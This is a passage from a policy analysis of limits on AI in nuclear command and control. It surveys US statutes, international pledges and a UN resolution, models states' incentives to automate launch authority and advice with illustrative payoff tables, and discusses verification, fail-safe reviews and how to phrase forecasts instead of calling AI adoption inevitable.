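| **Advising the leader** | The same tools may serve here, and indirect influence through intelligence reports is likely |
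| **Deciding** | No state says it wants this |
| **Sending the order** | Work under way on cybersecurity, with other uses proposed |
| **Carrying it out** | Guidance is automatic, but no state says it wants machines to launch on their own authority |

States are mostly adopting AI for steps where they would want better software whatever their rivals did, since nobody benefits from a false alarm. Advice is harder to classify, because AI output can reach the president through ordinary intelligence work without anyone adopting AI for nuclear use. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in the assessments behind nuclear options, so that leaders at least know when AI has shaped the advice they receive.

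## Limits on AI in nuclear command and whether they can last

Most government limits on AI in nuclear command apply to steps where no state says it wants to use AI. These limits vary in scope and in how binding they are.

| Limit | What it keeps in human hands | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| **US defence act, December 1987** | The decision to fire at ballistic missiles early in their flight | Binding on US agencies |
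| **American, British and French statement, July 2022** | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
| **Biden and Xi, November 2024** | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political, with no signed text |
| **US defence act, December 2024** | "Positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision | Policy statement in a statute, with no penalty |
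| **UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025** | Control and oversight of NC3 that uses AI | Recommendation |
| **Trump and Xi, November 2026** | Involvement in military decisions made with AI | An American official's remark |

### What the laws and promises cover

The oldest limit applies to missile defense. President Reagan's planned shield would have had to hit some Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when their engines are burning. At a Senate hearing in 1984, his officials said that computers might have to decide when to fire, and Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president. In the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), Congress barred federal agencies from supporting command systems that would let such a shield fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of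 authority".

That provision still seems to be in force. The government's February 2025 compilation of the act includes it, and the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* mark several neighbouring provisions as repealed but not this one. It had little effect on the armed forces for thirty years, because they never built the shield. But in 2017 Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop interceptors in space for boost-phase defence, and President Trump's Golden Dome plan of 2025 includes them.

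Detecting the launch and reaching the missile would use up most of the boost phase, so an officer might have only seconds to decide. Congress did not define an "affirmative human decision", so a commander who switched the system to automatic at the start of a crisis could claim to have made one. A newer provision in Chapter 551 of the U.S. Code allows only federal employees and members of the armed forces to decide to fire interceptors. Congress aimed it at companies that might sell missile defence by subscription, but its literal wording would also bar software from making that decision.

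No treaty covers the launch of nuclear weapons by a machine. The broadest promise of human control is one the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It mentions "informing" decisions, so it covers warning and advice as well as the decision itself. In February 2023 the United States included the same commitment in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join, but dropped it from the final version that November.

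President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government mentioned the steps that lead up to that decision, so the affirmation does not cover an AI system that shapes a leader's view of an attack.

Five weeks later Biden signed the defence act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 (reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", one of which is that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The section sets no penalty and withholds no money, and Congress also uses it to recommend AI for early-warning networks and planning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy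 for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps the final authorisation under human control. That overstates its reach, because the wording protects the crews' part in a launch and assumes that the president has made his own decision. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the section to what Biden and Xi had affirmed, but their statement was about the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the section is about carrying it out.

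The next year's defence act had nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), and the full House had passed its own version of the act by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). If the ban survives negotiations between the two chambers, it will replace "should not" with a prohibition.

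On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It asks nuclear-armed states to declare publicly that people will keep control of command systems that use AI, and that such systems will not decide on their own to use nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote is odd because the United States made much the same pledge in 2022. It may have objected less to the principle than to other states setting the terms.

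The United States and China have talked since then but have put less in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and that Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any.

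Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China could therefore deny having made it, and a later American government could ignore it. The sentence about nuclear weapons that both governments published in 2024 is still more specific than anything they put in writing in 2026.

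### Launch authority

If Russia let a computer launch its missiles without a human order, the United States would have to decide whether to do the same. A second automatic system would add another way for a war to start by mistake. If each system had a 1% chance a year of launching in error, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over thirty years would be about 26% with one system and 45% with two. American submarines could retaliate in any case, so the second system would add little to deterrence. On these assumptions, the United States does better by holding back alone than by automating too, so S is greater than P in the terms of the adoption threshold.

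The table gives invented payoffs for this case and four others.

| Use of AI | Both hold back (R) | Only this state adopts (T) | Only the rival adopts (S) | Both adopt (P) | When adopting is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch authority** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| **Launch authority, if automation makes threats believable** | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | When the rival is less than 33% likely to adopt |
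| **Launch authority, if a state without it must also give in to threats** | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | Always |
| **Advice, if speed matters only against a fast rival** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | When the rival is more than 33% likely to adopt |
| **Advice, if the faster side always gains** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Always |

In the first row, holding back is better by 3 if the rival holds back and by 2 if the rival automates. The threshold formula gives 3 ÷ (3 − 2), or 300%, which is higher than any probability can be. An official with these payoffs could be certain that Russia would automate its launches and still have no reason to copy it. A claim that rivals are bound to automate therefore cannot fulfil itself by changing that official's estimate of how likely that is.

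Claims that military AI is inevitable could still do harm within a country's own government. Officials who thought machines would end up with launch authority anyway might stop defending the rule against it, or stop asking whether a new system eroded the rule. The country's incentives to keep the rule would not prevent this, because nobody would be weighing them.

Lowther and McGiffin, who fear an attack that kills the leadership before it can order retaliation, would reject the first row. But the value of an automatic system against such an attack would depend on how well the enemy could strike first, and hardly at all on whether the enemy had automated its own launches. If this fear added 4 to the value of automating in both columns, automating would beat holding back by 5 to 4 in the first column and 4 to 2 in the second. The forecast that could undermine this limit is therefore about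 whether a country's forces and command would survive a first strike, such as a prediction that AI will soon make submarines easy to find. An official who wanted to keep people in charge of launches would do more good by protecting submarines and communications than by arguing about what Russia will automate.

The result would change in another way if automated threats are more believable, as some argue, because automating alone might then be worth 5, more than the 4 a state gets from mutual restraint. In the second row, the state gains 1 by automating if its rival holds back and loses 2 if its rival automates too. Automating is therefore the better choice only if the rival is less than a third likely to automate. A forecast that the rival will certainly automate would then be self-negating.

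The dangerous belief would be that a rival will hold back, because a state that believed this would be tempted to automate first. A state could also benefit from making its own automation look inevitable, so such a claim from Moscow might be a bluff. The third row is worse still. If a country that held back would have to give in to every automated threat, it would be better off automating regardless of what its rival did, and both would end up with 0.

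The evidence for these two rows is thin, because the British members of parliament did not find the automated threat more believable and no nuclear state has tried the tactic in public. The first row fits both General Cotton's refusal to let AI authorise nuclear operations and what the Americans have done since they learned of Perimeter.

### Warning and advice

Software that only makes warning sensors more accurate needs no limit. It becomes a problem if leaders come to rely on its speed. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that a state can fear missing a real attack as much as it fears a false alarm. They argue that fear of missing an attack could drive faster automation, and that fear of being left behind could push a state towards launching on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads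 have landed.

This is close to the fourth row of the table. Two leaders might each prefer slow advice from human staff as long as the other's staff is slow too. But if one expects the other to get prepared options from a machine within seconds, slow staff starts to look like a weakness. This is an assurance game, and enough talk of inevitability could lead both sides to switch to machines.

The fifth row describes a prisoner's dilemma. Faster advice is an advantage even against a slow rival, so forecasts about the rival don't change what either side does. Only an agreement that each side could check would stop both from seeking faster advice.

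American commanders have given reasons that fit both rows. In October 2024 Cotton said that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). An advantage over a rival is a reason to adopt AI even if the rival does not. In March 2026 his successor called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast amounts of data. That reason has little to do with rivals, and if it is the main one, a claim about China adds nothing to the case for adopting AI. Officials who cite China when their real problem is too much data make a limit harder to negotiate, because Chinese officials may believe them.

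Nobody has measured whether faster advice would help a president in a nuclear crisis. A leader with secure submarines can wait, which favours the fourth row, but one who thinks his missiles will be destroyed within minutes cannot. The same technology could therefore leave the United States in an assurance game while a country with a smaller, more vulnerable arsenal saw a strong reason to adopt it at once.

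### Where to draw the line

A limit on AI in one function is easier to keep than a limit on AI in general, and states have so far agreed only on the easiest function, the decision to use nuclear weapons. The usual objection to such limits is that "human control" has no agreed meaning. Su and colleagues point out that even "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) means different things in different countries. The American definition includes the infrastructure for planning, decision making and directing forces, while in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. A Chinese promise about NC3 could therefore cover much less than an American reader would assume.

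Their reply is to work on particular functions, starting with those that frighten both sides. Nuclear-armed states could tell each other which features of an AI system they would find destabilising, and then set principles on accountability and testing. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which pairs an American view with a Chinese one, takes a similar approach by asking what steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses. This would avoid the need for a general definition of human control. Two governments don't have to settle how much an officer must understand to count as being in control before they agree that no software may send a launch order.

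The objection applies more strongly to AI advice, because a president can keep his authority and still act on a summary that left something out. The Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that neglect creative responses. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has left them so little time that they must.

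More time would help with both problems. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, so that a president would not have to choose a response while the missiles were still in the air. People could then check the software's output before he decided. This limit does not mention AI, and it would also protect him against a human adviser's mistakes. But it would require much more of nuclear states than the 2024 promise does, because American planners value the option of launching land-based missiles before an attack destroys them.

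The association also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking a step towards nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would be easier to define than human control, because an engineer can test whether a block works.

### Checking what cannot be counted

The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but this method would not work for a limit on AI in nuclear command, because software cannot be counted. Governments would also refuse to show a rival how their launch orders travel, since this would help the rival block those orders.

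Whether a pledge needs verification depends on the function it restricts. If a state is better off holding back whatever its rival does, it can keep its pledge without checking that the rival is doing the same. Nixon gave up biological weapons on that basis, and Soviet cheating gave the United States no reason to resume its programme. The same is probably true of keeping launch authority with humans. Russia's refusal to join the pledge is worrying because it could lead to a Russian accident, but it gives the United States no reason to withdraw its own.

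In an assurance game, a state needs to know something about its rival, but less than people tend to assume. Suppose an American official thinks it 40% likely that China will use AI for nuclear advice, and that he should hold back if the probability is below 33%. Suppose also that American analysts use a method that would catch such a system half the time, and they find nothing. By Bayes' rule, his estimate should fall to 25%, since 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) is 0.25, so he should hold back. In this example, any method that would catch such a system more than a quarter of the time would be enough.

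Such methods exist, but they are crude. They include searching Chinese procurement requests, as the study that Singer cites did, interviewing defectors, and intercepting messages. If the official started at 80%, however, finding nothing with a method that catches half of violations would lower his estimate only to 67%, still well above the threshold. Officials who have heard for years that China is certain to adopt will therefore need much better evidence of restraint to change their minds than those who have not.

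States can also show one another what their systems produce without revealing how they work. Around New Year 2000, when people feared that old computers would misread the date, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched American missile-warning data, so that a computer fault would not be mistaken for an attack. A permanent arrangement like this could reassure each side about the other's warning software. It would help less with software that advises leaders, since no president would let a foreign officer read his options.

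### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also hold fail-safe reviews of its own nuclear systems. NTI defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that make the systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Among other things, it led the Navy to put coded locks on the launch systems of its missile submarines, which had relied on crew procedures until then. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

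Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions of earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She adds that developers of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers do not understand the models. A review would therefore have to begin by finding out where AI is already used, including in the intelligence and cyber systems that inform nuclear decisions.

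Such reviews are the best available answer to the problem of advice, because reviewers could trace a summary back to the program that wrote it and recommend that officers label it. They need no treaty, and a country benefits from its own review whatever its rivals do. But the findings are mostly secret, so a review doesn't reassure those rivals, and reviewers might conclude that a warning system would be safer with more AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigns for these reviews and so has a reason to be optimistic about them, but the change to the submarines shows that a review can alter how a force operates.

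Reviews do little to restrain officials who have already decided that delay is the greater danger, and Hegseth's waiver board could set aside any review that Congress had not required by statute. Congress could protect a review by writing it into law and withholding money for new nuclear AI tools until the reviewers had reported. Such a limit would be more durable than section 1638, since an official who ignored it would lose funding. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also calls for rules on safety, ethics and the law in the fiscal 2027 act.

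### What to say instead of "inevitable"

Someone who says AI will inevitably be mixed with nuclear weapons could instead make a forecast that others can check, such as "By the end of 2030, US Strategic Command will probably use machine learning to draft nuclear options for the president, unless Congress forbids it or the tools fail their tests."

The sentence names an actor, a function and a date, so people could check in January 2031 whether it had come true. Like Kennedy's 1963 warning, it contains the word "unless", so a member of Congress could see that there is still a decision to make. A Chinese planner would learn that the Americans expect one particular tool and that nobody is forecasting a machine with launch authority. A forecaster could add a percentage, such as 60%, and an official who heard it might still think it worth negotiating, which he would not if he had heard "inevitable".

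Commanders help make the decision, so they can do more than forecast. On launch authority, they could repeat Cotton's position without conditions and say that American forces will not let a machine order a launch, whatever other countries do. On AI tools that give advice, they could say what their decision depends on. An admiral who wants the tools because his staff cannot read all the data could say so without mentioning China. If he wants them only because he thinks China has them, he could say that he would stop if China turned out not to have them, and what evidence would convince him.
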